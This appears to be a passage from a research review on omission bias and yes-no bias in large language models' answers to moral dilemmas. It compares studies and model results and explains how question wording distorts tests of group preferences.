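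All three versions learned from the same original text and faced the same kind of dilemma. The base model didn't show the biases, so that text alone isn't enough to produce them. Centaur had further training and didn't show them either, so not just any further training produces them. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from post-training for chatbot use.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a base model may answer erratically, as some did in the hiring experiments, and a model that answers at random shows neither bias. Second, Centaur is a better control because it was trained to respond to experiments, but it learned from human choices, which show little yes-no bias, so this training could have removed a bias the model already had. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, also caution against using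 models in place of human participants, so Centaur's answers can't be taken as a human baseline.

Adding dilemmas with an obvious answer would help with the first weakness. If the base model chose the sensible option in every wording, its lack of bias on the harder dilemmas would be much more convincing.

Results from one model family can show that chatbot training can produce these biases, but not that other companies' training did the same or which step was responsible. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 because the developers have not released the base versions, but they could repeat it on other open models, such as Google's Gemma.

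Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers, a common method in post-training, is not enough to detect such biases. This is plausible because each answer can look sensible by itself. A rater who approves of a cautious "no" doesn't see that the model would also have answered "no" to the opposite question.

### Newer models on paired dilemmas

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that says "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die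 quickly in the second.

Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. But a model that answered at random would give two "no" answers in a quarter of the dilemmas and two "yes" answers in another quarter. The difference between the two rates is therefore a better measure of which way a model is biased. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Difference in points |
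|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | +42.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | +22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | +20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | +17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | +15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | −2.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

Most of the models lean towards "no" and inaction, but GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 show no clear lean, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans the other way. Lee and colleagues nonetheless call omission bias pervasive. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in Cheung's studies, so its bias may depend on the dilemmas chosen or the model version.

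Larger models answered "no" both times less often than smaller ones from the same family. The rate fell from 55% to 30% for Gemma 3, from 49% to 11% for Llama 3.1 and from 27% to 17% for Qwen3.5.

These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which another model gave conflicting answers when it played adherents of five moral theories. In a random sample from the full set of 657 dilemmas, the average rate for the eight main models was 17%, compared with 30% on the selected dilemmas. No people answered the dilemmas, so the study can't show whether the models amplify a human bias.

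The test also can't separate omission bias from yes-no bias, because "no" always means inaction. It is like asking only the two questions about leaving in the roommate example. Somebody who never acts and somebody who always says "no" would give the same answers. Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would distinguish them.

Asking the eight main models to think step by step removed their average lean towards inaction, although individual models still leaned towards action or inaction. The average rate of two "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, while the rate of two "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. The share of consistent answers rose only from 64% to 72%.

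Other instructions made the bias worse. When the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, they answered "no" to both versions in 40% of dilemmas. When they had to imagine the situation with the default reversed, the rate rose to 57%. Researchers therefore need to ask both versions themselves rather than tell a model to imagine the other one.

### How the yes-no bias has changed

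Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models 20 dilemmas, nearly all from Cheung's materials, and collected 1.35 million answers. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that action. Other versions of the questions reversed the order of "yes" and "no" or replaced them with labels such as A and B.

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". About 70 points of this gap came from the word itself and 21 from its position, because "yes" was listed first and the model tended to choose the last option. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than half of the planned sets of answers were complete. With reasoning, the gap shrank by 70 points.

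Some newer models showed little of this bias. GPT-5.6 Luna leaned towards "no" by 8 points without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes" by 7 to 12 points. Claude Opus 5 still leaned towards "no" without reasoning, but with maximum reasoning the difference was 28 points closer to zero.

However, a small difference between "yes" and "no" can hide a bias. When Huang replaced the words with A and B, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the affirmative verdict by 42 points. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved, and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. When Huang changed the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of replacing only "approve" with "oppose", the effect fell to between 7 and 13 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

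Another remedy is to let the model answer in its own words. In Huang's test, 97.5% of such answers gave a clear choice. Two other models, from different families, classified the answers and agreed on 99.3% of those both scored. Free answers remove the bias toward a printed "yes" or "no", but a model could still prefer inaction. Huang did not measure that preference, so it remains unclear whether the newest models have a stronger omission bias than people.

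### A false preference between two groups

A bias against answering "yes" and a bias against acting can both distort a comparison of whose life a model would save. Suppose a rescue boat can reach only one of two groups, and a model would save group A 55% of the time if the wording had no effect. Suppose also that the bias against "yes" makes the model 12 percentage points less likely to choose whichever group requires a "yes", and the bias against acting makes it 8 points less likely to choose whichever group requires the boat to change course.

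| The boat is heading for | Question | A saved | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Do you send it to A instead? | 55 − 12 − 8 = 35% | −30 |
| B | Do you leave it on course for B? | 55 + 12 − 8 = 59% | +18 |
| A | Do you send it to B instead? | 55 + 12 + 8 = 75% | +50 |
| A | Do you leave it on course for A? | 55 − 12 + 8 = 51% | +2 |
| Average | | 55% | +10 |

If people's gap were +20, a study that asked only one of the two questions would miss that the model reduces the human preference. Asking only about sending the boat to A would make the model appear to reverse that preference, and asking only about sending it to B would make the model appear to amplify it.

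Rewording the question without changing the boat's course cancels only the yes-no bias. The two questions about a boat heading for B average 47%, which still looks like a preference for B. Asking once about sending the boat to A and once about sending it to B cancels both biases, because choosing either group takes a "yes" and an action in one of the two questions. These two questions are enough to estimate the preference between the groups, and adding either of the others makes it possible to measure the two biases separately.

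The calculation assumes that each bias shifts the answers by the same amount in every version. That assumption fails when a bias is very strong. A model that always answered "no" would save each group half the time on average, even if it preferred one of them. Studies should publish the results for each wording as well as the average.

Huang found that wording had the largest effect on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and almost none where it strongly favoured one side. Wording is especially likely to affect the results of allocation bias tests, because two people who differ only in race or sex give a model little reason to prefer either.

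Doing nothing also favors one such person over the other, because it always saves whoever the boat was already heading for. A coin toss, which many models preferred for kidney patients, gives both an equal chance.

The distortion arises only when the test links one group to a particular answer. In Gao's hiring test, a bias against "yes" would lower callbacks for both Black and White names, because the model answered the same question about each candidate. The Moral Machine varied at random whether the car had to swerve, so a preference for staying on course should largely cancel out. But the flaw that Oh and Demberg found in the dilemmas for models usually tied one group to the same label, which had the same effect as not reversing the question.
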